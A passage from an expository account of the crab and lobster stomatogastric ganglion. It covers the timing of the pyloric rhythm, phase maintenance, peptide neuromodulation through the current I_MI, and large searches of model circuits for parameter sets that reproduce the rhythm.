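In *Burst-to-burst information resetting in sequential rhythmic neural activity*, Sanchez-Martin, Elices and colleagues (2026) set V_th to −35 millivolts and Δ to 5 millivolts for every synapse. With these values, a sending cell at −50 millivolts activates its synapse to about 5 per cent, and one at −25 millivolts to about 88 per cent. They set k to 0.025 per millisecond for the glutamate synapses and 0.01 per millisecond for the acetylcholine synapses. So once the sending cell's voltage has dropped well below V_th, s decays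 with a time constant of 40 milliseconds at a glutamate synapse and 100 milliseconds at an acetylcholine synapse. After 100 milliseconds of decay, about 8 per cent of the fast inhibition from AB remains, compared with 37 per cent of the slow inhibition from PD.

Of the two follower types, LP receives strong fast and weak slow inhibition, while the PY neurons receive the reverse. LP's inhibition therefore ends sooner, which helps LP fire before PY. In simulations, PY can fire before LP in circuits with the opposite mixture. The cells' own properties also contribute to this order. Martinez and colleagues note that PY neurons have much more I_A than LP, so they are slower to fire after inhibition ends.

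### The timing in 99 lobsters

In recordings from 99 American lobsters, the pyloric rhythm had an average period of 1.509 seconds, and bursts lasted an average of 0.582 seconds in PD, 0.399 in LP and 0.530 in PY.

| Event | Time after PD starts | Phase |
|---|---|---|
| PD starts | 0 s | 0 |
| PD stops | 0.582 s | 0.385 |
| LP starts | 0.803 s | 0.533 |
| PY starts | 1.141 s | 0.758 |
| LP stops | 1.202 s | 0.797 |
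| Next PD burst starts | 1.509 s | 1 |
| PY stops | 1.671 s | 1.106 |

The phases are averages of each animal's own phases, so they differ slightly from the average time divided by the average period.

Some of the bursts overlap. PD stops 0.221 seconds before LP starts, but LP keeps firing for 0.061 seconds after PY starts, and PY keeps firing for 0.162 seconds after the next PD burst starts. The standard deviation of the overlap between LP and PY was 0.060 seconds, so in some animals LP probably stopped before PY started. The overlaps also depend on the species. In *C. borealis*, Anwar and colleagues treat PY as starting at virtually the same time as LP ends, and ending at virtually the same time as the next PD burst starts. It is therefore fair to say that PY cuts LP off in the crab, but in the lobster the inhibition takes effect more gradually.

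The decay of the pacemaker's inhibition cannot account for PY's whole delay, even if graded release continues for a while after PD's last spike. With the decay rates above, about 11 per cent of the slow inhibition remains when LP starts, 0.221 seconds after PD stops, and less than 1 per cent remains when PY starts, 0.559 seconds after PD stops. PY's own currents and any inhibition from LP must cause the rest of the delay.

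### Why the diagram cannot predict the order

Model circuits with identical synaptic strengths can behave differently if their cells differ. A search through more than 20 million model circuits included five such circuits. In one, the cells burst in the normal order, and in another the order was PD, PY, LP. In a third, PY burst only once for every two cycles of the other cells, and in a fourth the bursts were irregular. In the fifth, LP fired continuously and the pacemaker and PY were silent, presumably because LP kept inhibiting the pacemaker.

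The modellers chose model pacemakers that burst by themselves, LP cells that recovered from weak inhibition within 250 milliseconds, and PY cells that took 300 to 500 milliseconds. These properties favoured the normal firing order but did not guarantee it. Cells that share a symbol in a wiring diagram also differed in other ways that mattered. Two of the model LP cells fired steadily when isolated, but after strong inhibition one fired a burst that ended by itself, while the other kept firing until the next inhibition. One model PY cell was silent until inhibited, then fired indefinitely.

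Fournier and colleagues compared the importance of cells and synapses more systematically. They built 100 model circuits with normal rhythms, each with 27 cell conductances and seven synaptic conductances. They then randomly changed either all the cell conductances or all the synaptic ones, raising the maximum change in steps to 100 per cent and running 1,000 trials at each step. In all 100 circuits, the rhythm survived changes to the synapses better than changes to the cells.

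The size of that difference is hard to interpret, since each trial changed 27 cell values but only seven synaptic ones. Fournier and colleagues also point out that strengthening an inhibitory synapse has less effect as the receiving cell's voltage approaches the synapse's reversal voltage. They caution that a circuit dominated by excitatory synapses might behave differently. For the pyloric circuit, though, the result suggests that the wiring diagram omits the values the rhythm is most sensitive to.

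### What the account explained by about 1980

By 1980, physiologists could explain where the rhythm came from and, in outline, why the bursts came in their usual order. The pacemaker group drove the rhythm, and the other neurons fired on rebound. Hartline's simulation supported this account. Selverston and Miller published a study of the individual pyloric neurons in 1980.

Much of the detail in this account came later, including Eisen and Marder's work on AB and PD. Golowasch and Marder did not publish their measurements of LP's ionic currents until 1992. Without such measurements, a modeller could describe how a cell rebounded but not which channels caused the rebound. Explaining the order in which the cells fire at one speed also does not explain what happens when the rhythm speeds up or slows down.

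### How phases stay constant

If the average lobster's period doubled to 3.018 seconds, LP would have to start 1.61 seconds after PD to keep its phase of 0.533. If LP had a fixed recovery time, its delay would stay at 0.803 seconds, its phase would fall to 0.27, and the pattern of movement would change with speed. Across animals, real pyloric neurons come much closer to constant phase. Anwar and colleagues recorded from 28 crabs whose average periods ranged nearly fivefold, from 0.423 to 2.038 seconds. The phases at which PD stopped and LP started and stopped did not change significantly with the period. The phases also stay steady when warming within a moderate range speeds up the rhythm.

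When experimenters change the period in a single animal, phases vary more. Martinez and colleagues controlled the voltage of one PD neuron and replayed a recording of its own activity at five speeds. The LP neuron's timing fell between constant delay and constant phase.

They then used dynamic clamp to replace LP's synaptic input with an artificial one. In this technique, a computer continuously reads the neuron's voltage and injects the current that a chosen synaptic conductance would produce at that voltage. When the inhibition always lasted 300 milliseconds, LP's phase fell steeply as the period grew. When the inhibition instead took up 30 per cent of every cycle, the phase still fell, but by less.

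Martinez and colleagues tested LP with a more realistic synaptic input that lengthened with the period. LP seemed to hold its phase fairly well when they measured from the start of the PD burst, but it did barely better than a constant delay when they measured from the end. Much of LP's apparent ability to keep phase therefore comes from its input, and explaining it partly means explaining why the pacemaker's bursts lengthen with the period.

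A simple model accounts for LP's share. Martinez and colleagues assumed that LP stays silent as long as its synaptic conductance is above a threshold, g*. If the conductance decays exponentially from a peak of g_max at time t_peak, LP's delay is

Δt = t_peak + τ × ln(g_max / g*),

where τ is the time constant of the decay and ln is the natural logarithm. LP's phase is this delay divided by the period. They fitted the model to their data with a τ of 26 milliseconds, a g* of 0.021 microsiemens and a peak at 43 per cent of the cycle. With a g_max of 0.4 microsiemens, the second term comes to about 77 milliseconds. LP's phase is then 0.51 at a period of one second and 0.47 at two seconds.

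Strengthening the synapse can correct this drop. Many pyloric synapses weaken with repeated use, a process called synaptic depression, and recover more fully during longer cycles, so their strength rises with the period and delays LP. But the delay grows only logarithmically with strength. To keep a phase of 0.51 at a period of two seconds by strength alone, g_max would have to increase about 19 times. This is consistent with Rabbah and Nadim's conclusion that changing synaptic strength does not determine the proper phase.

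Moving the peak of the inhibition from 43 to 47 per cent of the cycle would have the same effect. Martinez and colleagues found that changing the inhibition's strength and peak time together could hold the phase constant over the widest range of periods. But their laboratory had earlier measured the peak moving relatively earlier within the inhibition at longer periods, the opposite of the shift needed to keep the phase constant. Those measurements came from experiments that controlled the pacemaker directly, and Martinez and colleagues suggest that the peak might behave differently when temperature, neuromodulators or differences between animals change the period.

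Comparing animals has not identified a simple compensating mechanism either. Anwar and colleagues found several features of LP's synaptic input that varied with LP's phase across crabs and seemed to be good candidates. They then applied 80 artificial inputs of different shapes to isolated LP neurons at a fixed period of one second. The features that had correlated with phase had little effect on when LP fired, and the features with the greatest effect hardly differed between animals. A search for correlations could easily miss the latter, because a property that is constant across animals cannot correlate with anything.

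When the period changes from one cycle to the next, most of the change occurs in the later part of the cycle, whereas across animals PD's burst lengthens in proportion to the period. Sanchez-Martin and colleagues recorded from 23 European green crabs and found that the interval from the start of LP's burst to the start of the next PD burst increased linearly with that cycle's period, while the duration of the PD burst did not vary with the period. Intervals in one cycle were also unrelated to those in the next, unless a slow trend ran through the whole recording.

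Slower processes within the cells may help make up this difference. *Activation of high and low affinity dopamine receptors generates a closed loop* describes evidence from spiny lobsters that a conductance changing over seconds to minutes could adjust the PY neurons' rebound to a new period. A study of crab LP neurons found a similar mechanism, but neither study identified the channel. In *Cellular mechanisms of phase maintenance in the pyloric motif*, O'Brien, Barnett and Cymbalyuk (2013) modeled another possible mechanism. They controlled a model neuron's burst duration, the interval between its bursts and its delay before firing by coordinating shifts in the voltages at which a potassium current and I_H activate. Neuromodulators can change currents in this coordinated way, so phase maintenance may depend partly on chemicals that do not appear in the wiring diagram.

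## How neuromodulators get many outputs from one wiring diagram

More than 20 neuromodulators act on the STG of *C. borealis*, and they allow the same neurons and synapses to produce many versions of the pyloric and gastric mill rhythms. According to Harris-Warrick's *Mechanisms for Neuromodulation of Biological Neural Networks*, they do this by changing which cells are active, how strongly the synapses act, and how each cell responds to its inputs. None of these changes requires a new connection. Marder's *Dynamic Modulation of Neurons and Networks* goes further, concluding that a functional circuit exists only in a particular chemical environment. If so, the wiring diagram shows which connections are available, and the modulators present determine which of them form a working circuit.

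### From release to effect

Modulators reach the STG from nerve endings inside it and from the blood. The ganglion lies in an artery, so hormones in the blood flow over its neurons. Nerve endings often contain several signalling substances. According to *Peptide Cotransmitters as Dynamic, Intrinsic Modulators of Network Activity*, one projection neuron, modulatory commissural neuron 1 (MCN1), contains the small transmitter GABA and the neuropeptides proctolin and CabTRP Ia, which are short chains of amino acids that neurons use as signals.

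A typical modulator takes effect in four steps:

1. It binds to a receptor protein on the surface of a neuron. Neurons without a matching receptor do not respond directly.
2. The receptor activates other proteins inside the cell, often starting with a type called a G protein.
3. These proteins start a chain of reactions that alters ion channels or the release of transmitter at a synapse.
4. The neuron's currents change, and so do its firing and its effect on other neurons.

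In a conductance-based model, step 4 can mean a change in a maximal conductance, the strength of a synapse, or the voltage at which a channel opens. Rodriguez (2014), in *Distinct Circuit States Enable State-dependent Flexibility in a Rhythm Generating Network*, notes that such changes can outlast the signal by minutes, hours or days.

Researchers know less about step 3 than about the other steps. In 2000, Marder's laboratory reported tests of several drugs that block common signalling pathways. Two had no apparent effect on the response to peptides, although the researchers tried each only twice. A third, which blocks the calcium-sensing protein calmodulin, made the responses to proctolin and CabTRP Ia larger and changed how they depended on voltage. Calmodulin therefore probably helps activate or regulate the channel, but the experiment did not identify the rest of the chain.

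### One current for several peptides

Golowasch and Marder reported in 1992 that proctolin activates an inward current in LP. This is I_MI, the modulator-activated current that helps AB burst. A common way to model it is

I_MI = g_MI × m_∞(V) × (V − E_MI),

m_∞(V) = 1 / (1 + exp((V_h − V) / k)).

V_h is the voltage at which half of the channels are open, and k sets how steeply the open fraction rises around that voltage. If g_MI is 1 nanosiemens, E_MI is −10 millivolts, V_h is −45 millivolts and k is 5 millivolts, the inward current is about 2 picoamperes at −60 millivolts, 22 at −40 and 10 at −20.

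I_MI peaks in the middle of the voltage range, whereas an ordinary leak with the same reversal voltage would be largest at −60 millivolts. I_MI therefore has little effect while inhibition holds the neuron's voltage down, but it drives the voltage up more strongly as the voltage rises. A neuron with enough of this current tends to swing between low and high voltages instead of settling between them.

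Marder's laboratory later compared proctolin with five other substances: CabTRP Ia, crustacean cardioactive peptide (CCAP), red pigment concentrating hormone (RPCH), the peptide TNRNFLRFamide, and pilocarpine, a drug that mimics acetylcholine at some receptors. The researchers blocked spikes and much of the inhibition between cells, then swept LP's voltage from −90 to 0 millivolts in 1.2 seconds, with and without each substance. They subtracted one recording from the other to isolate the current the substance added. All six substances produced a similar current in LP. In cultured neurons, the responses also shared an unusual sensitivity to calcium. Removing most of the calcium from the saline made the current lose its peak and vary with voltage almost like a leak current.

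Similar curves could still come from different channels. But if proctolin and CabTRP Ia open the same channels, a saturating dose of one should leave almost none for the other to open. The researchers bathed LP in a near-saturating dose of one peptide and then added a puff of the other. The puff had almost no effect in either order, with three experiments for each.

The peptides do not all share one receptor. LP responded to all six substances, but VD responded to all except CCAP and RPCH. If the six used the same receptor, a neuron that responded to one would respond to all. The pathways must therefore converge after the receptors, somewhere in the signalling chain or at the channel.

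The same current also differs from cell to cell, peaking at −50 to −40 millivolts in LP and at about −20 millivolts in VD. The researchers could not determine why. *Frequency-Dependent Action of Neuromodulation* adds that the proctolin-activated current in LP is larger when the voltage is rising than when it is falling, and that the current depends on how quickly the voltage rises. The formula above omits this because it gives a single current for each voltage.

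### Why one current can produce different rhythms

The peptides affect the rhythm differently largely because their receptors are on different neurons. The table shows where three of them activate I_MI in the pyloric circuit of *C. borealis*.

| Peptide | AB | PD | LP | PY | VD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proctolin | yes | yes | yes | most | yes |
| CCAP | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| RPCH | yes | no | yes | no | no |

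In 2001 Marder's laboratory tested whether this distribution could explain the difference between the rhythms the ganglion produces in proctolin and in CCAP. They bathed the ganglion in CCAP, then used dynamic clamp to give the PD and PY neurons an artificial version of the current that proctolin would have activated. The CCAP rhythm became statistically similar to the proctolin rhythm. This is good evidence for the explanation because they supplied the missing current without adding proctolin.

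Peptides also change synapses. According to measurements summarised in *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output*, proctolin and CCAP each strengthen the synapses between the pacemaker group and LP in both directions. RPCH strengthens the synapse from LP to the pacemaker group, but its effects on the other pyloric synapses are unknown.

Differences between animals also make it hard to match a peptide to a pattern. *Modulation by neuropeptides with overlapping targets results in functional overlap* (2024) tested proctolin, CCAP and RPCH after removing the natural supply of modulators. None of the peptides restored the original speed of the rhythm, but all restored the relative timing of the neurons. On average, the proctolin rhythm differed from the other two, which could not be told apart. But the proctolin rhythms still overlapped with the others, and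 machine-learning programs had only moderate success in identifying the peptide from a recording. The location of the receptors can therefore explain an average difference between two peptides even if each peptide does not produce a recognisable rhythm in every crab.

### Neurons that switch and circuits that merge

Neurons can switch circuits, so modulators may do more than adjust a circuit's speed and strength. Weimann's discovery that many gastric mill neurons in the crab fire in pyloric time suggests that neurons don't belong permanently to one circuit. In 1989 Scott Hooper and Maurice Moulins reported in *Science* that sensory input could switch a lobster neuron, VD, from one network to another by changing the neuron's membrane properties. VD left the pyloric rhythm and began to fire with the cardiac sac rhythm, the slow rhythm of the stomach's storage chamber.

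Marder's laboratory tested whether the switching neurons VD and LG in the crab help generate the rhythms they join or only follow whichever circuit drives them hardest. The researchers disturbed the neurons' firing while the pyloric and gastric mill rhythms were running. Disturbing a neuron should be able to shift a rhythm's timing only if the neuron is part of the circuit that generates it. The researchers concluded that VD and LG were working members of more than one pattern-generating circuit.

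Neuromodulators can also merge whole circuits. Dickinson, Mecsas and Marder (1990), in *Neuropeptide fusion of two motor-pattern generator circuits*, applied the peptide RPCH to the stomatogastric nervous system of the spiny lobster. The cardiac sac and gastric mill rhythms had run separately, but in RPCH the neurons of both circuits fired together in a single new rhythm. The peptide had strengthened synapses between the circuits that were previously too weak to coordinate them. A wiring diagram that includes these synapses would not show whether the animal has two circuits or one.

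*Construction of a pattern-generating circuit with neurons of different networks* (Meyrand, Simmers and Moulins, 1991) reports a more drastic change in the European lobster, *Homarus gammarus*, caused by a pair of modulatory neurons called the PS cells. The oesophageal, gastric mill and pyloric circuits each produced their own rhythm until the PS cells began to burst. Their bursting disrupted these rhythms and drew neurons from all three circuits into a new one, suited to swallowing, in which the oesophagus and stomach have to move together. *Dynamic construction of a neural-network from multiple pattern generators* (Meyrand and colleagues, 1994) describes the PS cells as building a new network from neurons that otherwise belong to other networks.

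RPCH had joined two existing circuits, but the PS cells took members from several circuits and disrupted the original rhythms. In both cases, a list of circuits and their members was accurate only for one chemical state. The changes were too quick for the neurons to have grown new connections, so the synapses that each new circuit used must already have existed.

LPG, like IC and VD, can take part in two rhythms at once. In the crab it normally fires only with the pyloric rhythm, but the peptide Gly¹-SIFamide makes it produce gastric mill bursts as well. In *Neuropeptide Modulation Enables Biphasic Internetwork Coordination via a Dual-Network Neuron*, Gnanabharathi, Fahoum and Blitz (2024) found that pyloric cycles became shorter during LPG's gastric mill bursts and longer during IC's. Both effects disappeared when they killed the LPG neurons with light. LPG can shorten the cycles by directly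 exciting the pacemaker group through electrical synapses. IC probably lengthens them indirectly, by inhibiting LPG so that the drop in its voltage spreads through the same synapses and slows the pacemaker.

A neuron's two roles may also have separate causes. In other experiments on LPG, only the gastric mill circuit regulated LPG's gastric mill bursts. LPG could coordinate the other neurons in that circuit, but they could also coordinate without it.

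### Two circuits behind one chewing pattern

Different modulators can also produce the same pattern through different circuits. In 2007 Saideman, Blitz and Nusbaum reported that they could start the crab's gastric mill (chewing) rhythm either by stimulating MCN1 or by bathing the STG in a peptide called CabPK. The motor patterns were essentially the same, but different sets of neurons generated them. With MCN1 stimulation, MCN1 itself was part of the rhythm generator. With CabPK, the pyloric pacemaker neuron AB became essential.

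LG, which closes the lateral teeth, is central to both versions. When MCN1 drives the rhythm, a cycle runs as follows:

1. Int1 fires and inhibits LG, so the teeth stay open.
2. MCN1 releases CabTRP Ia, which gradually activates I_MI in LG.
3. I_MI becomes strong enough for LG to overcome the inhibition and fire a burst, which closes the teeth.
4. LG inhibits Int1 and also the endings of MCN1, which stop releasing the peptide.
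5. I_MI fades, LG stops firing, and Int1 starts again.

The build-up and decay of I_MI set the timing of this cycle. CabPK also activates I_MI in LG, but the peptide is always in the saline, so LG cannot turn its supply on and off. In these conditions I_MI provides steady excitation, and a different current sets the timing.

Rodriguez identified this current and called it I_Trans-LTS because it is a slow, transient current that turns on at low voltages. It inactivates while LG's voltage is high and recovers while Int1 inhibits LG. When the inhibition eases, the recovered current helps LG rebound into a burst. A computer model of AB, Int1 and LG alone generated a similar rhythm. Rodriguez then tested both currents in the living neuron, using dynamic clamp to inject a negative version of either I_MI or I_Trans-LTS and cancel the real one. The CabPK rhythm stopped in both cases. Injecting artificial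 versions of the currents together with rhythmic inhibition made LG burst much as it did in CabPK.

The two circuits produce the same pattern but do not always respond the same way to another modulator. Rodriguez added CCAP, which circulates as a hormone, and found that it shortened the chewing cycle in CabPK but lengthened it in the MCN1 rhythm. The hormone probably acted on LG in the same way each time. In CabPK the extra I_MI helps LG rebound sooner, while in the MCN1 rhythm it outlasts the supply of CabTRP Ia and keeps LG firing longer.

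Unlike CCAP, sensory feedback affected both circuits similarly. The gastropyloric receptor (GPR) is a sensory neuron that responds to stretch in stomach muscles. When Rodriguez stimulated it while the teeth were drawing back, it prolonged that movement in both circuits. GPR acts on the endings of MCN1 in the MCN1 rhythm, but on LG and Int1 in the CabPK rhythm. Two circuits that work differently can therefore match in their output, and even in their response to one test, such as stimulating GPR, but respond differently to another, such as applying CCAP.

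### Three ways to switch the same neuron

Gabrielle Gutierrez, Timothy O'Leary and Marder studied the same difficulty in a model with only five neurons in *Multiple mechanisms switch an electrically coupled, synaptically inhibited neuron between competing rhythmic oscillators* (2013). Two fast neurons, f1 and f2, inhibit each other and fire alternately. Two slow neurons, s1 and s2, do the same at a lower frequency. The fifth neuron, the hub, has electrical synapses with f1 and s1 and receives inhibition from f2 and s2.

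The hub's voltage follows the equation

C × dV/dt = −I_ion − g_el × (V − V_f1) − g_el × (V − V_s1) − g_in × s_f2 × (V − E_s) − g_in × s_s2 × (V − E_s).

I_ion is the current through the hub's own channels, g_el is the conductance of each electrical synapse, and g_in is the maximal conductance of each inhibitory synapse onto the hub. As before, s is the degree to which a synapse is active and E_s is its reversal voltage.

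The two electrical terms add up to −2 × g_el × (V − (V_f1 + V_s1) / 2), so the electrical synapses together pull the hub towards the average voltage of f1 and s1. If f1 is at −20 millivolts and s1 is at −50, that average is −35. When f1 falls to −60, it drops to −55. f2 inhibits the hub while f1 is quiet, so f1 and f2 both push the hub to fire in time with the fast pair. The slow pair pulls it towards the slow rhythm in the same way, and the balance of these inputs helps determine which rhythm the hub joins.

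Gutierrez and her colleagues found that any of three changes could switch the hub between the rhythms:

- Changing g_el alters the pull of f1 and s1. It also alters how much current passes between the two pairs through the hub.
- Changing g_in alters the inhibition that reaches the hub from f2 and s2.
- Changing the inhibition within each pair leaves the hub's synapses alone, but alters the rhythms that the hub receives.

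An experimenter who saw only the hub's firing could not tell which conductance had changed. Even if blocking the electrical synapses switched the hub, the experimenter would learn only that these synapses can control the switch, not that the animal normally uses them to do so. The same reasoning applies to experiments that use drugs, genes or light to control neurons in larger brains.

The effect of a change also depends on the circuit's existing synaptic strengths. Gutierrez and Marder later altered the excitability of one neuron in the five-cell model at many synaptic strengths. In some circuits the change affected mainly that neuron, while in others it affected the whole network. The model shows that even a complete wiring diagram and a recording of every cell's rhythm may be consistent with more than one cause. Its neurons are much simpler than real ones, so it cannot show which of the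 three mechanisms a crab uses.

### Hormones and feeding

Most experiments add one modulator at a time, but a crab's blood carries many hormones, and the mixture changes after a meal. *Feeding state-specific hormonal tuning of neural circuit modulation* tested the natural mixture. Researchers took blood from crabs unfed for at least 24 hours and from crabs that had eaten a few grams of fish an hour earlier. They added Gly¹-SIFamide to each type of blood and to saline, then bathed isolated ganglia in each solution for 15 minutes. They chose a dose, 1 micromolar, that was too low to start a gastric mill rhythm reliably.

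In saline, the peptide Gly¹-SIFamide only occasionally started the gastric mill rhythm. The same dose started it more often in blood from unfed crabs, and more often still in blood from fed crabs. Blood without the added peptide never started it. A dose ten times higher in saline was about as effective as the lower dose in unfed blood. One or more other hormones in the blood must have strengthened the peptide's effect, because chemical analysis found no peptides of the Gly¹-SIFamide family in either type of blood.

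Blood from fed animals may contain more of a hormone that helps the peptide, less of one that opposes it, or both, but the researchers did not identify these hormones. The peptide was also less likely to start the rhythm if the ganglion had already received it in either type of blood or at the high dose in saline.

Blood from unfed crabs does not strengthen every chewing rhythm. In earlier experiments, researchers started a gastric mill rhythm by stimulating sensory neurons that activate MCN1 and another projection neuron. Blood from fed crabs changed that rhythm, but blood from unfed crabs did not. The comparison with the later experiments is imperfect because only the earlier preparations had their commissural ganglia, but the difference is consistent with Rodriguez's finding that a hormone's effect depends on which circuit is already active.

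### Mixtures and differences between animals

Schneider, Cronin and their co-workers proposed in *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output* that adding more modulators makes rhythms less varied between crabs. Each peptide has its own distribution of receptors, which may differ between crabs, but many peptides activate the same current, I_MI. A moderate dose of several peptides might therefore activate I_MI more evenly across animals than the same total dose of one.

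In 15 crabs, researchers cut the nerve that carries modulatory input to the STG, then applied proctolin, then proctolin with CCAP, then both with a third peptide. They kept the total concentration the same, so each peptide in the final mixture was at a third of that concentration. They measured variability in the rhythm's frequency with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

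Removing the natural modulators roughly doubled this coefficient. At a total concentration of 30 nanomolar, it fell with each peptide the researchers added and rose again when they washed the peptides out. The differences in phase between animals changed in the same way. At 1 nanomolar, extra peptides did not consistently reduce the differences in frequency or phase, and neither did the mixture at a saturating 1 micromolar.

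The order of the doses could have affected the result, because every preparation that received the 30-nanomolar mixtures had already received the weaker ones. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment on 25 more crabs without the weaker doses, and most features of the rhythm again became less variable as they added peptides. They still applied proctolin first, then two peptides, then three, so time and earlier exposure could still have influenced the result. Variability rose after washing, which makes a simple effect of time less likely.

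When the researchers isolated LP from its inhibitory input, mixtures of several peptides did not make its responses more alike across crabs than one peptide did. The mixtures' effect on the circuit may therefore come from how its neurons interact. Even within the circuit, the mixtures did not make the spiking of the PD neurons steadily more uniform, and they did not consistently increase cycle-to-cycle regularity within individual crabs.

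A modulator can also have different effects on neurons that behave alike but have different channels. Suppose a neuron bursts if two of its conductances add up to at least 20 units, and otherwise fires steadily. One neuron has conductances of 2 and 10, and another has 10 and 2. Both total 12, so both fire steadily. A modulator that doubles the first conductance raises the totals to 14 and 22, so only the second neuron starts to burst.

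Fyon, Franci and colleagues (2026) simulated a way around this problem in *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators*. Their circuit controls the legs of a four-legged animal, but its neurons come from a model of STG cells with seven types of voltage- or calcium-dependent channel. One group of neurons carries the pattern for a gallop and another the pattern for a trot. The group for the current gait fires in bursts, and its inhibition imposes the pattern on the motor neurons, while the other group fires steadily. The modulator changes the gait by switching which group bursts and which fires steadily, leaving all the connections in place.

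The modulator in this model does not change every neuron by a fixed amount. Fyon and colleagues summarise each neuron's many conductances as three numbers, which describe how its currents amplify or oppose a voltage change on fast, slow and very slow timescales. In matrix form,

g_feedback = S × g_max,

where g_max is the list of maximal conductances, S is a table of how much each one matters near the firing threshold, and g_feedback is the list of three results. Very different conductances can give the same three numbers. A controller compares these numbers with target values for bursting or steady firing, and adjusts a few conductances until they match. In the example above, it would add 8 units to each neuron instead of doubling one conductance.

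With this controller, 200 model networks switched from gallop to trot, even though conductances differed up to fivefold between them. The gaits worked when each had two modulated neurons that inhibited each other, but not when each had only one. Modulation can therefore change the output of highly varied circuits with fixed wiring if the amount of modulation depends on the state of each cell. The controller has direct access to the model's conductances. A real neuron would need some internal signal instead, and the model does not identify one.

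### What remains unknown in the living animal

The peptides a projection neuron releases act at particular places and times, often alongside other transmitters, so the circuit can respond to them differently than to the same peptides in the saline (Blitz 2023, *Neural circuit regulation by identified modulatory projection neurons*). Feedback can also alter the timing of release, as LG's inhibition of MCN1 does during chewing. Several projection neurons contain proctolin, but stimulating them produces different motor patterns because they release different cotransmitters with it.

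The combined effect of modulators can also be hard to predict from their separate effects. *Three members of a peptide family are differentially distributed* gives an example from the leech, in which octopamine and serotonin each promote swimming but together inhibit it. Order can matter too, as in the spiny lobster, where the cardiac sac circuit responds differently to proctolin after receiving RPCH.

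Researchers cannot test every possible mixture of modulators. If each of 20 modulators were either present or absent, there would be 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations, and testing each once at a rate of one an hour would take about 120 years. If each could be absent, weak or strong, there would be almost 3.5 billion. Many combinations probably have similar effects, because many peptides activate the same current, I_MI, and one peptide can leave little of it for another to activate. But this reasoning does not apply to dopamine and serotonin, which each change several currents, or to the peptides' effects on synapses, which are less well studied.

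Chemical analysis of the blood can identify many circulating hormones, but it does not measure what nerve endings release near a particular neuron. Even in the isolated nervous system with its natural inputs connected, no one knows how many modulators are acting on each pyloric neuron at any moment.

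## How many parameter sets give the same rhythm in models

Even under constant chemical conditions, a wiring diagram doesn't show how strong each synapse is or how many channels each cell has. Modellers can set these values themselves and count the combinations that produce a normal pyloric rhythm. They have found a very large number of them, though these are only a small share of all possible combinations.

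### A search through 20 million circuits

Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder published a very large search of this kind in 2004. Their three-cell model had a pacemaker that combined AB with the two PD neurons, an LP neuron, and one PY neuron that represented all the PY neurons. Seven inhibitory synapses joined the cells. The pacemaker had both a fast and a slow synapse onto each of the other two cells. LP inhibited the pacemaker and PY, and PY inhibited LP.

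Each synapse could have a strength of 0, 3, 10, 30 or 100 nanosiemens, and the three synapses onto PY could also have a strength of 1 nanosiemens. A strength of 0 means no connection. At 100 nanosiemens, the synapse holds the receiving cell close to the synapse's reversal voltage while the input lasts.

The cells came from an existing database of almost 1.7 million model neurons, which differed only in the maximal conductances of their eight currents. Nine of these neurons matched the real pacemaker on every measure the modellers used, 31 rebounded from inhibition as LP should, and 57 rebounded as PY should. The modellers picked five pacemakers, five LP cells and six PY cells that covered as wide a range of properties as possible. The number of circuits was therefore

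5⁴ × 6³ × (5 × 5 × 6) = 5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000.

Two of the chosen pacemakers show how different the conductances of similar neurons can be. When isolated, one bursts every 1.46 seconds and the other every 1.64 seconds. The table gives their maximal conductances in millisiemens per square centimetre.

| Current | Pacemaker with a 1.46 s period | Pacemaker with a 1.64 s period |
|---|---|---|
| Sodium | 400 | 300 |
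| Transient calcium | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Slow calcium | 6 | 2 |
| Transient potassium, I_A | 50 | 10 |
| Calcium-dependent potassium | 10 | 5 |
| Delayed rectifier potassium | 100 | 125 |
| Hyperpolarisation-activated, I_H | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Leak | 0 | 0 |

Simulating and sorting all the circuits took a cluster of computers several months. The first test checked only the order of the bursts. The pacemaker had to stop before LP started, and LP had to start before PY started and stop before PY stopped. About 20 per cent of the circuits (4,047,375) passed.

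The second test compared these circuits with the recordings from 99 American lobsters on 15 measures of the rhythm, such as its period, the length of each burst and the phase at which each cell started firing. A circuit passed only if all 15 measures fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. Its period, for example, had to be between 0.952 and 2.067 seconds, and LP had to start firing at a phase between 0.426 and 0.640. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent of the total.

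Some of these circuits had very different conductances. The modellers plotted two circuits whose voltage traces were hard to tell apart, and every membrane and synaptic conductance they chose to show differed at least threefold between the two.

The range of two standard deviations is fairly generous, so the modellers also made a much stricter comparison. They chose one fast, one medium and one slow circuit, and looked for others within 10 per cent of each on all 15 measures. They found 534 matches for the fast circuit, 633 for the medium one and 207 for the slow one. Within each group, most synapses still ranged from absent to the maximum strength. The three groups used different pacemakers, though, because the pacemaker largely sets the period.

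The exception was the synapse from LP to PY, whose strength exceeded 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1 per cent of the 452,516 circuits and never exceeded 30. It is also weak in the animal. A strong synapse would presumably keep PY silent for too long, since PY has to start firing at about the time LP stops.

Other tendencies in the model circuits also matched the animal. LP tended to receive strong fast and weak slow inhibition from the pacemaker, PY usually received strong slow inhibition, and the synapse from PY to LP tended to be strong. The modellers had not selected circuits for any of these features, so the match is good evidence that the model resembles the real circuit in the respects that matter for burst order. It also shows that we can infer something about synapse strengths from a rhythm, even if the rhythm does not determine them.

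### What the percentage means

The figure of 2.2 per cent depends heavily on the modellers' choice of cells that already behaved like isolated pyloric neurons, which made success much more likely. In *Effortless, Simulation-Efficient Bayesian Inference using Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), Vetter, Gloeckler and colleagues instead picked all the cell and synapse conductances of a similar model at random, and 99 per cent of the circuits produced voltages so implausible that the usual measures of the rhythm could not be calculated.

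*Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) argues that the striking result of the 2004 search is not the percentage but the range of the synaptic conductances, which spans two orders of magnitude. That seems right, but the range probably overstates how much the circuits differ in practice. An inhibitory synapse can pull a cell's voltage only as far as the synapse's reversal voltage, so raising its conductance from 30 to 100 nanosiemens may change little.

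The model was also much simpler than the ganglion. It left out VD and IC, treated AB and PD as one cell, gave every part of a neuron the same voltage, and had synapses that did not weaken with repeated use. It had no muscles or sensory feedback, so the 15 measures describe bursts, not stomach movements. Prinz, Bucher and Marder called such models semi-realistic. They pointed out that a real circuit must keep working when neuromodulators change its cells and synapses, and this requirement might rule out many of the circuits they had accepted.

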